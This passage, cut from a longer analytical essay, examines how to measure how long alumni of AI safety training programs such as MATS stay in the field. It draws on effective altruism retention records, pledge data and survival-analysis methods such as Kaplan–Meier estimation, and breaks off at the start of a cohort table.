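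Manual searches also work on a larger scale. According to CRAC, the University of Toronto looked for 5,268 former postdoctoral fellows and found 88% of them, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each search. The searchers used staff directories, publications, personal websites and LinkedIn, and required a second reliable source before accepting a result. *From goal to outcome* describes a team that found 95% of a university's biomedical PhD graduates from 1997 to 2021. When one team member couldn't find a graduate, two colleagues tried. The team also recorded when each job began, so it could calculate how long people stayed in each position.

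Shared names are a common source of error. In *Where do our students go?*, a study of graduates of a German medical school, researchers labeled each search reliable, unreliable or unsuccessful. A result was unreliable if they found someone with the right name but couldn't confirm the person had attended the school. They analyzed only the reliable results, which prevents mistaken identity but may favor people who publish a full résumé.

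At Toronto's pace, looking up the 85 MATS alumni who did not answer in 2024 would take between 21 and 43 hours. If the search found 88% of them, about ten people would still be missing, and the range of possible values for the share of alumni working in the field would shrink from 54 percentage points to about 6. Looking up only a random sample would also help a lot. If an evaluator found 30 of the 85 and 20 of those worked in the field, the estimate for all alumni would be 72%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. CRAC did something similar for the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences. It surveyed holders of the academy's early-career awards and then searched the web for those who had not taken part.

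Perfect records would still leave the problem of small numbers. West estimated that detecting a fall in annual retention from 95% to 90% would take 185 people. This matches the standard formula for comparing one group with a fixed rate of 95%, using the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real change:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 185

The calculation assumes the 95% is exact. An evaluator would need about 435 people in each cohort to compare two cohorts whose rates are both uncertain. MATS takes around 120 fellows per cohort, so its annual exit rate could double from one cohort to the next and MATS would be unable to tell the change from chance.

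### Borderline jobs

Two evaluators who find the same alumni can still report very different shares working in the field. ArtsJournal's *What do college students in the arts do after graduation?* (2014) compares two reports on American arts graduates. One used census data and found that 10% worked mainly as artists. The other surveyed alumni of selected institutions and found that 51% of recent graduates were professional artists. The alumni survey included designers and architects, whom the census report left out. The two reports also covered different people, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to non-response.

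The effect is easier to isolate among teachers. *Teacher Attrition and Mobility* (Taie and Lewis, 2023) reports that 8% of American public school teachers left teaching between 2020–21 and 2021–22, and that 39% of those who left still worked for a school or district in another role. Counting those people as still in the field lowers the exit rate from 8% to about 5%.

A stricter definition of AI safety work lowers the share of alumni counted as working in the field at a given time, but it can raise the retention rate. In a hypothetical program with 100 alumni, 50 have full-time paid safety jobs soon after it ends, 30 do borderline work such as unpaid research, and 20 do neither. Two years later, 45 of the 50 still have safety jobs and the other five have left the field. Of the 30 who did borderline work, six now have full-time safety jobs, 12 still do borderline work, and 12 have left.

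| | Only full-time paid jobs count | Borderline work also counts |
|---|---|---|
| In the field at the start | 50 | 80 |
| Snapshot share two years later | 51% | 63% |
| Retention of those in the field at the start | 90% (45 of 50) | 79% (63 of 80) |

The strict rule for who counts as having entered the field excludes the people most likely to leave it. A program could therefore report a higher retention rate and a lower entry rate just by switching to that rule.

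Unpaid independent research is perhaps the hardest case to classify. MATS's 2024 figures include 21 independent researchers. If a third were unpaid, excluding those seven would reduce the share in the field from 78% to 68%. Pay is a poor test of whether research is useful, but it is easier to verify than effort, and researchers without funding are probably more likely to leave soon. Hours worked would be a better basis for estimating impact.

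Part-time work also affects the result. Someone who works on AI safety one day a week for five years contributes one researcher-year, the same as someone who works full-time for a year and then quits. But a survival curve that counts any involvement would show the first person staying five times as long.

A doctoral student may not have settled on a thesis topic when the evaluator asks. One MATS alum had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project. Another planned to pause a PhD to join a safety team at Anthropic. That move would be a change of employer within the field if the PhD was about AI safety, but an entry or return to the field if the PhD was about something else.

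Whether a policy job counts can also depend on whether evaluators go by what people do or why they do it. The MATS respondent in US government AI policy focused mainly on building experience, but hoped that good policy would make AI safer. If the daily work were about how agencies buy software, it would count under BlueDot's test of whether safety motivates the work but not under a test of the work's content. An evaluator using LinkedIn can see the job title but usually not the motive.

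These decisions can change a retention figure as much as real departures do. West judged that five of the 39 people had moved to new jobs within effective altruism. A stricter evaluator who counted all five as exits would have 11 exits instead of six, and retention would fall from 95.3% to 91.5%. West calculated that detecting a slightly larger drop than this would take 185 people.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by recording what people do before deciding who counts as still in the field. CRAC describes such a system, which a coalition of 39 mostly North American research institutions has used for life scientists. It records the sector someone works in separately from the type of job, and has categories for further training and for people whose work is unknown. For AI safety alumni, evaluators could usefully record pay, weekly hours, the subject of the work and the dates it began and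 ended. Two people could then classify each career independently and publish how often they disagreed, and anyone who preferred a different definition could recalculate the result.

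## Five- to nine-year records from the effective altruism community

The longest published records of people similar to AI safety alumni come from the effective altruism movement. Many early AI safety workers entered the field through that movement, and its members, like many fellows, tend to be young people who choose a career partly for the good they expect to do. In a few cases, someone has counted how many members of a group were still involved five to nine years later.

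Effective altruism and AI safety have since become more separate. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, describes AI safety as a field with its own institutions and with student groups that often displace effective altruism groups on campuses. *the soul of ea is in trouble*, an essay on the effective altruism movement's forum, describes a trend of people who once called themselves effective altruists now identifying only as working on AI safety. These people have left the community while staying in the field, but the essay gives no count of them.

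*More empirical data on 'value drift'* (Todd, 2020) is the most careful review of the records. Its drop-out rate is the share of people who stop both taking part in the community and doing work that the community commonly considers high-impact. A researcher who moves from AI safety to a malaria charity has therefore not dropped out, and neither has one who stays in AI safety but avoids the community. Any AI safety worker who does drop out has also left the field, so attrition among AI safety workers should be at least as high as their drop-out rate. However, most people in these records worked on other things, so the figures are only a rough guide even to that minimum.

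### Savoie's 38 acquaintances

The best-known figures, which are also the most pessimistic, come from Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018). It lists 38 people met during Savoie's first year in the movement, about five years earlier. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by taking a job at one of the movement's organizations or running a local group.

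Savoie divided them into "50% donors" and "10% donors", which were rough levels of commitment and didn't always refer to money. Someone who worked long hours for an effective altruism organization and put the movement first in most decisions counted as a 50% donor, and someone who ran a local group but gave other things priority counted as a 10% donor. After five years, 9 of the 16 people in the 50% group and 8 of the 22 in the 10% group had kept up their commitment. Nobody had moved from the 10% group to the 50% group, and 21 of the 38 people (55%) had become less committed.

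Some of the 21 had only cut back. Savoie later estimated that about three-quarters of those who left the 50% group had moved to the 10% level, and Todd used this estimate to calculate that only about 2 of the 16 had dropped out completely. Adding the 14 who left the 10% group brings the total who dropped out completely to about 16 of the 38, or 42%. The more committed people seem to have stayed longer, but the groups are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

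Savoie included only people whose later lives were familiar enough to judge. Savoie notes that this probably understates the losses, because friendships with people who leave the movement tend to fade. Savoie also did not count a change of cause as a departure, as in the post's example of a donor who switches from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, to the Against Malaria Foundation. An evaluator of an AI safety program would want to count a similar career change as a departure.

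### The groups in Todd's review

Todd, who then led the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, added several groups whose members had closer ties to the movement. The smaller groups provide little evidence about the true drop-out rate. For each group, the last column of the table gives the highest true rate that would still produce as few departures as the group had at least one time in 20.

| Group | Follow-up | People | Dropped out | Highest compatible rate |
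|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011 | 9 years | 17 | 3 (18%) | 40% |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 6 years | 69 | About 10 (14%) | 23% |
| Speakers at the retreat | 6 years | 24 | 1 (4%) | 18% |
| Staff at the retreat | 6 years | 14 | 0 | 19% |
| 80,000 Hours' top career changes | About 2 years | About 27 | 0 | 11% |

The retreat provides the best of these records because its attendance list dates from 2014, before anyone knew who would stay. Todd and several colleagues went through the 69 names, using their own knowledge first and engagement data for unclear cases. Of the ten people who had dropped out, one was a speaker. If speakers were no more likely to stay than anyone else, there would be about a 7% chance of finding one or none among the ten, which is moderate evidence that closer involvement goes with longer stays. Most of the staff were not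 also speakers, which leaves roughly 30 newer or less involved attendees. The other nine departures came from this group, so nearly a third of it had left.

The test for staying was lenient. Todd counted people as still involved if they were doing something as demanding as giving 10% of their income to effective charities. Someone who had planned a career in AI safety but became a banker and donated would pass. Todd recognized that more people had reduced their involvement than had dropped out, but did not count how many in the whole group had reduced it. Of the 14 staff, 12 still worked for effective altruism organizations. Todd counted the other two as retained partly because they would probably still be interested in high-impact roles. Judging retention by current jobs alone might have produced a loss of 14% instead of zero.

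Estimates of how many people had left the 2011 team varied even more. In 2018 a commenter on Savoie's post searched public information on the 17 members and could not tell what four of them were doing, which suggested a loss of 24% after six and a half years. Todd, one of the 17, counted three as gone in 2020 and thought one of them had left in the previous two or three years. His count implies that only two had left by about 2018, when the commenter suspected four.

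Todd did not always know what the others were doing either. Earlier in 2020, Todd had written that not much had changed since 2018, and another former member of the team replied that one colleague no longer really identified with effective altruism. The commenter hadn't known what four people were doing, and by January 2022 one of them was working for the Centre for Effective Altruism again. A survival curve that treated the first departure as final would have wrongly counted that person as gone.

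At a second organization, which Todd doesn't name, about 14% of early staff had dropped out after about six years. That is close to the figure for the 2011 team. Early staff are an unusual group in any organization, though the 2011 team was less exceptional than it sounds. One member said that they were all students and volunteers, and that people had to work only about five hours a week for a year to be on the list.

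The 80,000 Hours group is made up of people whose career changes the organization rated most highly. Todd estimated that they had been followed for about two years on average, and found that none had left. But if the true departure rate were about 11% over two years, a group of 27 would still have no departures about one time in 20. At that rate, roughly a quarter would leave within five years. Todd also notes that people may be unlikely to drop out so soon after changing jobs.

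### From five years to a whole career

Todd combined these records with personal judgment to estimate losses over five years. The estimates include people who reduce their involvement without dropping out:

| Level of involvement | Estimated loss over five years |
|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and with close social ties to the movement (about 500 people) | 10% |
| The roughly 2,000 most engaged people | 20% |
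| Enthusiastic, but without such close social ties | 30% |
| Pledged to donate, but not otherwise very involved | 40% |

The second row describes the typical commitment of someone who works for an effective altruism organization, so it is probably the best match for a fellow who has found a job in AI safety. Spread evenly over five years, 10% and 20% are about 2% and 4% a year. Both are below the 5% to 17% range implied by West's search for employees of these organizations, partly because people can quit such a job without becoming less involved in the movement.

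Todd then made a further assumption, that the exit rate falls the longer someone stays. The losses in the early groups seemed to be concentrated in the first few years, and Todd guessed that the rate in years five to ten would be 50% to 75% of the rate in the first five. For the most engaged people, Todd's illustration has 10% leaving in the first five years, 7% of the remainder in the next five and 15% of those still left between years 10 and 30. The chance of staying throughout is then

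0.90 × 0.93 × 0.85 ≈ 0.71

Todd rounds this to 70% and treats it as the chance of staying for a whole career. On that assumption, someone with 40 working years ahead would stay involved for about 30 of them on average. Todd had previously assumed that a typical member would stay for less than half a career, so the new estimate shifted much of the expected benefit to work done 15 or more years in the future.

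The 70% estimate depends mostly on years that nobody had observed. The longest follow-up in the review was nine years, and the illustration assumes that the exit rate falls below 1% a year after year 10. If people kept leaving at 10% every five years, 53% would remain after 30 years. The estimate also describes the 500 most committed people. If each of the three losses is doubled, to match Todd's 20% for the wider group of 2,000, the chance of staying for 30 years falls to 48%.

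### Thousands of pledges

Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, has far more data than anyone else in the movement. In 2014 it estimated very roughly that 5% of members dropped out each year, which Todd converted to 23% over five years. Its more recent records show a much faster decline.

Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, measured the share of members who recorded at least one donation in each year after pledging. The records cover about ten years, and this curve fits them closely:

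P(t) = 0.278 + (0.594 − 0.278) × (1 − 0.48)^t

In the first year, 59.4% of members record a donation. The share then falls toward a floor of 27.8%, closing 48% of the remaining gap each year.

| Years since the first | Share recording a donation | Fall since the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | |
| 1 | 44% | 26% |
| 2 | 36% | 18% |
| 3 | 32% | 11% |
| 4 | 30% | 7% |
| 5 | 29% | 4% |

About 70% of members are thus not recording donations after five years, but many of them never started. In a discussion of the evaluation with Giving What We Can, a reader calculated that 34% of people who had pledged before 2022 had not reported a single donation by February 2023. Retention is more fairly measured among the 59% who recorded a donation in the first year. If nobody started later, about half of that group had stopped recording donations after five years. That loss is higher than Todd's 40%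 for this group and more than twice the loss implied by the 2014 estimate.

Recording donations is voluntary. Several readers of *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*, a forum post that charts the records by year of pledge, say they still give but have stopped reporting, and one had barely reported in ten years. But they still read the movement's forum, so they may not be typical of people who stopped reporting. When Giving What We Can surveyed members who didn't record donations, it found no clear sign that most of them were giving. Whitfield adds only 14% to the recorded total to allow for missing gifts.

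These data support Todd's assumption that losses slow down, but do not necessarily show that they almost stop. Whitfield's curve has a floor, so in it hardly anyone leaves after year five. The forum post's charts show a sharp early fall followed by continuing losses of about 2% to 6% a year, with later groups falling faster than earlier ones. Over 30 years, an annual exit rate of 2% would leave 55% of the people who remained after the early fall, and a rate of 6% would leave 16%.

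Giving What We Can's model assumes that members give for 35 years, but it has data for only the first ten, and about two-thirds of the recorded donations it predicts fall after that. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation (executive summary)* (Whitfield, 2026) reports that members drop out faster than the earlier analysis had suggested, although those who stay give more over time. People who took a temporary trial pledge before the full one were much more likely than the average member to keep giving. Some of that difference is probably selection, since people who dislike the commitment can leave during the trial, before they become full members.

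A pledge also differs from a job in that keeping it takes money but little time, so a member can forget about it without changing anything else in their life. A researcher who takes a lower salary to work on AI safety may stop donating and still be doing what field-building programs are meant to encourage.

### After the collapse of FTX

All the groups in Todd's review joined the movement before it had a major public scandal. Todd gave this as a reason future losses might be higher, and assumed in every estimate that the movement would continue in roughly its existing form. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors and most prominent members.

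About a year later, Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, asked 398 people how their involvement had changed over the past year. In response, 39% said they were less engaged, 29% said they were more engaged and 31% reported no change. Only about 4% had stopped working on any effective altruism projects, and about 3% had stopped donating to them.

The survey reached people mainly through an email to earlier respondents and a post on the movement's forum. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that people who had withdrawn completely were much less likely to see it or reply, so 4% is probably too low. FTX also does not explain all of the change. Respondents who explained their dissatisfaction also complained about the movement's leadership and choice of causes, and only 13% named FTX as a very important reason.

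The most common change, made by about 31%, was to stop referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. If some of them worked in AI safety, a study that relied on people identifying with the movement would have wrongly counted them as having left the field. Records from before 2022 are less prone to this error, but fewer AI safety workers now belong to the movement they describe.

*CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that participation in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programs declined moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025. These figures count everyone who took part each year, including newcomers, so they do not show how many earlier participants stayed.

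One of the counts comes closer to measuring careers. The center uses LinkedIn to identify people who hold jobs it considers high-impact and who, in the previous three years, took part in one of its more involved programs or used its website or forum. This count rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025. An AI safety researcher who stayed in the same job but lost touch with the center would eventually drop out of the count. The center could separate such people from those who changed careers by checking how many of the 2,250 still held a high-impact job a year later.

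Following up on Todd's groups again would be even more useful. A new search for the 69 people at the 2014 retreat would give a twelve-year record that includes the FTX collapse.

### Other movements

Whether Todd's estimates are high or low depends on what is normal for people who join a cause when young. For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) spent a day looking for comparable groups and concluded that effective altruism was probably slightly better than average at keeping highly engaged members. The comparison uses Todd's 20% over five years, so the weaknesses of that estimate also affect West's conclusion.

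West's table mistakenly compares a yearly drop-out rate for vegetarians with a five-year rate for everyone else, which affects the conclusion. It lists the vegetarians' five-year rate as 14% to 26%, about the same as that of effective altruists. Those figures come from an Animal Charity Evaluators estimate that people stay vegetarian for 3.9 to 7.2 years on average. If the exit rate is constant, the yearly rate is one divided by the average stay, which gives 14% (1 ÷ 7.2) to 26% (1 ÷ 3.9).

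If people can leave at any moment, the share who leave within five years is 1 − e^(−5/L), where L is the average stay in years. This gives 50% for an average stay of 7.2 years and 72% for 3.9 years. After a reader noticed the mistake, West corrected the text to 53% to 77%, which is slightly higher because that calculation lets people leave only once a year. The table and its introduction still have the old comparison, in which effective altruism does no better than vegetarianism. With the corrected figure, effective altruism does better, even against Todd's 40% for people who have pledged to donate but are not otherwise very involved.

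Vegetarians don't quit at a constant rate, however. Another reader pointed out that the average probably combines many people who quit quickly with a few who continue for decades. In that case, more than 72% could quit within five years.

The comparison with churches depends almost entirely on the definition of leaving. West used a study of former members of youth groups at large Southern Baptist churches. Of those who had been most committed as teenagers, 42% no longer reported high involvement, which West converted to 54% over five years. But only 8% reported neither high nor moderate involvement, or about 10% over five years by the same method. The lower figure is closer to Todd's test, under which people could cut back a great deal without counting as having left. It is also too low, because the researchers recruited through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, which people who had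 left the church were less likely to see.

Only the third group has a record long enough to test Todd's assumption about later decades. In 1964 Freedom Summer recruited volunteers, mostly students, to work unpaid for civil rights despite severe violence. About 20 years later, a study found that 48% of the volunteers were active in some social movement, compared with 33% of people who had applied but withdrawn before the project began. Todd's illustration implies that 77% of the most engaged effective altruists would still be involved after 20 years. The Freedom Summer figure may be low because the civil rights movement won some of its main aims during the 1960s, but it also includes people who had moved to other movements or had stopped and come back.

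## How short follow-up periods distort retention figures

Most alumni of AI safety programs finished too recently to have track records as long as those available for people in the effective altruism movement. MATS first ran in the winter of 2021–22, and about 65% of the 446 fellows it had counted four years later took part after the summer of 2023. Evaluators therefore have to judge careers that could last decades from their first few years. Several common methods for doing so give badly wrong answers, even if every alum replies truthfully.

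The calculations start from the survival curve. If h₁ is the exit rate in the first year after entering the field, h₂ the rate in the second, and so on, then

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

Suppose for now that all alumni enter the field as soon as they finish the program. Let n₁ be the number who finished one year ago, n₂ the number who finished two years ago, and so on. The snapshot share is then an average of points on the survival curve, weighted by the size of each cohort:

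snapshot share = [n₁ × S(1) + n₂ × S(2) + …] ÷ [n₁ + n₂ + …]

The share of all alumni still in the field depends on how fast the program has grown as well as on how long people stay. Because of censoring, retention also can't be measured beyond the time since the oldest cohort finished. If that cohort finished four years ago, even perfect records cannot give S(5), the share of alumni still in the field after five years.

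### Growing programs

Imagine a program whose cohorts double in size each year, and whose alumni leave the field at a steady 15% a year:

| Years since the program | Alumni | Still in the field (rounded) | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 204 | 85% |
| 2 | 120 | 87 | 72% |
| 3 | 60 | 37 | 61% |
| 4 | 30 | 16 | 52% |
| All | 450 | 344 | Snapshot share: 76% |

In a snapshot of all alumni, 76% are still in the field, but only 52% of the oldest cohort remains. More than half of the alumni finished just a year ago and have had little time to leave. With four cohorts of equal size, the same exit rate would leave 68% of all alumni in the field at the time of the snapshot.

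A program whose cohorts kept doubling in size could report a figure like this indefinitely. After ten cohorts, its snapshot share (the proportion of all alumni in the field at that time) would still be 74%, though only 20% of the first cohort would remain. If the ten cohorts were equal in size, the snapshot share would be 46%.

A change in growth can also look like a change in retention. If the next cohort in the example has 480 people, the snapshot share at next year's count will be 75%. If it has 240 again, the share will be 72%. The exit rate is 15% in both cases, but a funder might take the lower share as a sign that alumni had begun to leave faster.

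MATS has grown less steeply than this, but enough to affect its retention figure. Its winter 2023–24 program had 63 scholars. Ryan Kidd, answering questions for MATS during a later fundraising round, said it had 100 fellows twice a year. The summer 2026 program was the largest to date, with 120, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, and MATS moved to three fellowships a year that autumn. The 80% that MATS reports covers alumni who finished before 2025. Leaving out the newest cohorts reduces the distortion, but the figure still averages people about a year out of the program with people more than three years out.

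### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The standard way to estimate a survival curve from records like these is the Kaplan–Meier method. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, a medical tutorial, explains that it requires knowing how long each person was observed and whether observation ended because they left. The method calculates, for each year, the fraction of people observed that year who stayed, then multiplies the fractions together.

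Applying it to the example requires whole numbers of people, so suppose the cohort of 30 shrinks to 26, 22, 19 and then 16, the cohort of 60 to 51, 43 and then 37, the cohort of 120 to 102 and then 87, and the cohort of 240 to 204.

1. All 450 alumni have completed a first year, and 67 left during it. The fraction who stayed is 383 ÷ 450, or 85.1%, which is also S(1).
2. Of the 383 who stayed, 204 belong to the newest cohort and have not had a second year yet. The estimator drops them at this point without counting them as exits. That leaves 179 people, of whom 27 left during their second year. The fraction who stayed is 152 ÷ 179, or 84.9%, so S(2) is 0.851 × 0.849, or 72%.
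3. Another 87 people drop out of the calculation because they finished only two years ago. Of the remaining 65, nine left during their third year, so S(3) is 0.723 × 56 ÷ 65, or 62%.
4. The last step rests on the 19 members of the oldest cohort who were still in the field after three years. Three of them left, so S(4) is 0.623 × 16 ÷ 19, or 52%.

The easiest step to get wrong is removing the 204. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* gives the rule that the number at risk falls both by the people who left and by those whose observation has ended. An evaluator who carried the 204 into the second year would be counting them as having stayed for two years, and would put S(2) at 79%.

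Ignoring the newer cohorts and reporting that 16 of the first 30 alumni remain gives nearly the same answer, 53%, but with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The Kaplan–Meier margin at four years is about 12 points, because the estimate uses data from 450 people for the first year. At one year the margin is only 3 points. The curve is least certain at its far end, where one more departure among the last 19 people would lower S(4) from 52% to 49%. *Survival Analysis Part I* suggests that it may be sensible to stop drawing the curve before observation runs out.

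The method also assumes that people who entered at different times have the same chances of staying. *General Internet service assessment by latency including partial measurements*, which applies the estimator to delays in computer networks, lists this among its conditions. The assumption is doubtful for AI safety, where the number of jobs, the sources of funding and the kinds of people applying have all changed since 2022. In the example, the first part of the curve comes mostly from last year's 240 alumni and the end comes entirely from the first 30. If the newer recruits are less committed, the curve will overestimate how many of them stay into their fourth year.

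The estimator also doesn't correct for alumni who stop answering. Suppose the 27 people who left in their second year never reply again, and the evaluator treats them as censored after one year. The second year then appears to have no exits, so S(2) stays at 85% instead of falling to 72%.

Surveys also leave exit dates uncertain, a problem statisticians call interval censoring. An alum who was in the field at a 2024 survey and outside it at the next one in 2026 could have left at any time in between. Dating every such exit to the second survey would make stays look about a year too long on average, so evaluators do better to ask alumni when their last safety job ended.

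### Projecting early losses forward

Growth makes retention look better than it is, but evaluators can also make it look far worse by assuming that early losses will continue. Suppose 20% of entrants leave in their first year and 3% a year leave after that. After ten years,

0.80 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.61

so 61% remain. Someone who had only the first year's figure and assumed that 20% would go on leaving every year would predict 0.80¹⁰, or 11%.

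Longer follow-up reduces this error only slowly, because the high first-year losses stay in the average. After three years, 75% of entrants are still in the field, an average loss of 9% a year. Projecting that rate forward gives 39% retention ten years after entry. With five years of data, the ten-year projection rises to 50%, which is still 11 points too low.

Data on real subscribers show the same error. *How to Project Customer Retention* (Fader and Hardie, 2007) reports 12 years of retention for two groups of customers at an unnamed subscription business. Among regular customers, 63.1% remained after one year and 17.3% after twelve. Projecting the first year's loss rate forward would have predicted 0.4% after twelve. Among high-end customers, 86.9% remained after one year and 39.4% after twelve, while the same method would have predicted 19%.

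Fitting a curve to several years of data didn't reliably help. Fader and Hardie fitted three simple curves to the first seven years of the high-end group and extended them to year twelve. The straight line was 81% too low and the exponential 30% too low. The quadratic fitted the first seven years almost perfectly, but then turned upward, as if canceled customers were returning, and was 92% too high. An evaluator with a few years of alumni data could easily make the same mistake, since a close fit to the early years is poor evidence that a curve will predict later ones well.

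Leaving AI safety is a bigger step than canceling a subscription, so subscribers' exit rates are no guide to how quickly alumni leave. But retention commonly falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it does in Giving What We Can's pledge records.

### Groups with different exit rates

One reason for that shape is that the people most likely to leave go first. Suppose 200 people enter AI safety. Half have a constant 30% chance of leaving each year, perhaps because they came to try the work out, and the other half have a constant 3% chance.

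| Year | Likely leavers at the start | Likely stayers at the start | Exit rate of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 70 | 97 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 49 | 94 | 12.2% |
| 4 | 34 | 91 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 24 | 89 | 8.8% |
| 6 | 17 | 86 | 7.4% |

The group's exit rate more than halves in five years only because the people more likely to leave go sooner, though the decline can look like growing commitment. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) applies the same reasoning to released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each of them may be becoming less likely to reoffend, or some may have already reformed when they were released, while those who never would were soon back in prison.

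The size of the effect depends on how much people differ. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026), which concerns borrowers who repay their home loans early, derives a general rule: differences between individuals pull the group's rate down at a speed equal to the variance of their rates. The version for yearly exit rates that stay fixed for each person is

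fall in the group's exit rate = variance ÷ (1 − average exit rate)

In the example, each person's rate is 13.5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.135², or 0.0182. Dividing by 0.835 gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, which is the fall from 16.5% in the first year to 14.3% in the second.

Fader and Hardie built a forecasting model on this idea. In the model, each customer has a fixed chance of canceling every year, and that chance varies between customers. With the same seven years of data from which the simple curves had forecast poorly, the model's predictions for year twelve were only 4% too high for high-end customers and 2% too high for regular ones.

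Very different forecasts of long-term retention can fit the same two years of data exactly. Suppose that 80% of a program's entrants remain after one year and 70% after two. If the average annual exit rate over those two years continues, 17% will remain after ten years. If the second year's exit rate of 12.5% continues, 24% will remain. If people differ in how likely they are to leave in the way Fader and Hardie's model assumes, 45% will remain.

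The model's success doesn't prove that no customer became more loyal, since a different process can produce the same curve. *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited* (Fader, Hardie and colleagues, 2018) extended the model so that each individual's chance of leaving could also change over time.

The distinction affects what an AI safety funder should do. In the example, 48% of entrants remain after six years. Suppose a funder guarantees everyone's salary for the first year, so that nobody leaves until the second. If entrants are of two fixed kinds, the guarantee only postpones departures by a year, and 51% remain after six years. If instead everyone starts with a 16.5% chance of leaving and becomes more settled with each year in the field, the guarantee carries them past the year when they are most likely to leave, and 57% remain. The gain is more than twice as large in the second case,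 even though both groups would have had identical survival curves without the guarantee.

To start checking how much of the decline in the exit rate is due to selection, an evaluator could group entrants by something known when they started, such as previous research experience or whether their first job was permanent. If the exit rate falls steeply overall but barely falls within each group, selection explains most of the decline.

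A fall in the exit rate may also be temporary. Suppose the likely stayers in the example instead have a 1% chance of leaving in the first year, and that chance rises by one percentage point every year, perhaps because their families grow and a lower salary becomes harder to accept. The overall exit rate falls from 15.5% in year one to 9.9% in year six as the likely leavers leave, then rises to 11.2% by year ten. An evaluator with six years of data would see only the decline, even though nobody in the group had become less likely to leave. Todd's assumption that the exit rate keeps falling after the first decade has this weakness, because the data behind it end before a later rise would be visible.

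### Alumni who enter late

The calculations so far measure retention from the end of the program, but many alumni are still studying for a degree at that point. In MATS's winter 2023–24 program, 48% of scholars were studying for a bachelor's degree, a master's or a PhD. A doctoral student whose thesis is on something other than AI safety would count as having left the field six months later, even if they planned to join a safety team after graduating.

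Suppose that 100 people complete a program. Fifty take safety jobs immediately, 30 go back to unrelated degrees, and 20 never enter the field. Two years later, ten of the first 50 have left, while 20 of the students have graduated and started safety jobs. The share of alumni in the field has risen from 50% to 60%, although a fifth of the original entrants have gone. The arithmetic is

share after two years = 0.50 × S(2) + 0.20 × S(0) = 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.60

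A survival curve can never rise, so a rising share must include new entrants. To measure retention, an evaluator has to count each person's time in the field from the day they enter it. The 20 former students are at the beginning of their first year, so they provide no data on S(2) yet.

An early check can therefore understate how many people a program will eventually bring into the field, while a later one can obscure how many have left. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports that the number of participants in the field rose from 18 at the start of the course to 123 two years later. These figures avoid the distortion from growth because they cover a single cohort. But BlueDot doesn't say when the newcomers entered, so we can't tell how many a six-month check would have missed.

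### Extensions paid for by the program

An early check of MATS fellows has the opposite problem, because about 75% of them go on to the extension that MATS funds. MATS gives this figure in its call for applicants to the summer 2026 program, but doesn't say which cohorts or how many people it covers. On its page for the same program, MATS says only that "some fellows" will be offered an extension.

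The last extension for which MATS published a headcount was smaller and ran for four months from April 2024. Fifty scholars applied and MATS accepted 36, equal to 57% of the 63 people in the preceding winter program. Those accepted also had to find their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, two grantmakers that support AI safety work. A place in the 2024 extension was therefore some evidence that an outside funder valued the person's research, while a place under the current terms is mainly evidence that MATS values it.

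All 36 worked full-time throughout, so a survey in June 2024 would have found them all in the field. About five months after the extension ended, 11 of the 18 people MATS heard from (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, and another four were doing some safety-related work. Because only half the group responded, the true share in full-time safety work could have been anywhere from 31% to 81%, down from 100%.

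The effect on a whole cohort could be large. If 75 of 100 fellows enter an extension and 15 of the others find safety jobs, 90% of the cohort is in the field four months after the main program. If the 75 then do as well as those 18 respondents, about 46 of them will be in full-time safety work once their extensions end, and the share for the cohort will fall to 61%. A survival curve would show many exits between the sixth month and the end of the first year, when the funding runs out, so extrapolating from the period before or after those exits would give a poor forecast.

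Research done during an extension may be valuable, and an estimate of impact should include it, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone else will employ the fellow afterward. Evaluators could record program-funded work as a separate category, or wait until the last extension has ended before measuring retention.

The 80% figure largely passes this test because MATS published it in the winter of 2025–26, when even a 12-month extension should have been over or nearly over for everyone it covers. The later figure of 75%, for alumni who finished before 2026, is harder to interpret because it may include people from the summer 2025 program who were still on extensions when MATS counted them.

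### Reporting by years since the program

A program can avoid the distortion from growth without the Kaplan–Meier estimator by reporting the share of alumni in the field separately for each cohort, with the number of years since that cohort finished. In the first example, the four rows of percentages show a steady decline that isn't visible in the combined 76%.

England's Department for Education publishes a table showing, for each year of qualification, how many teachers qualified and what percentage were teaching in state-funded schools one to ten years later. John Howson, a commentator on teacher supply, notes that 59.2% of those who qualified in 2010 were in service after ten years. That is equivalent to losing 5.1% of those remaining each year. The percentages include some people who took their first teaching job late, so they slightly overstate how many of the original entrants stayed.

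No AI safety program is known to publish such a table for all its alumni. The nearest thing is the MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, which gives results by cohort. MATS lists the main program and the extension separately. Adding them together, and dating the cohorts from MATS's numbering, gives this:

| Program | Time since the main program | Respondents | Said they worked at an AI safety organization |
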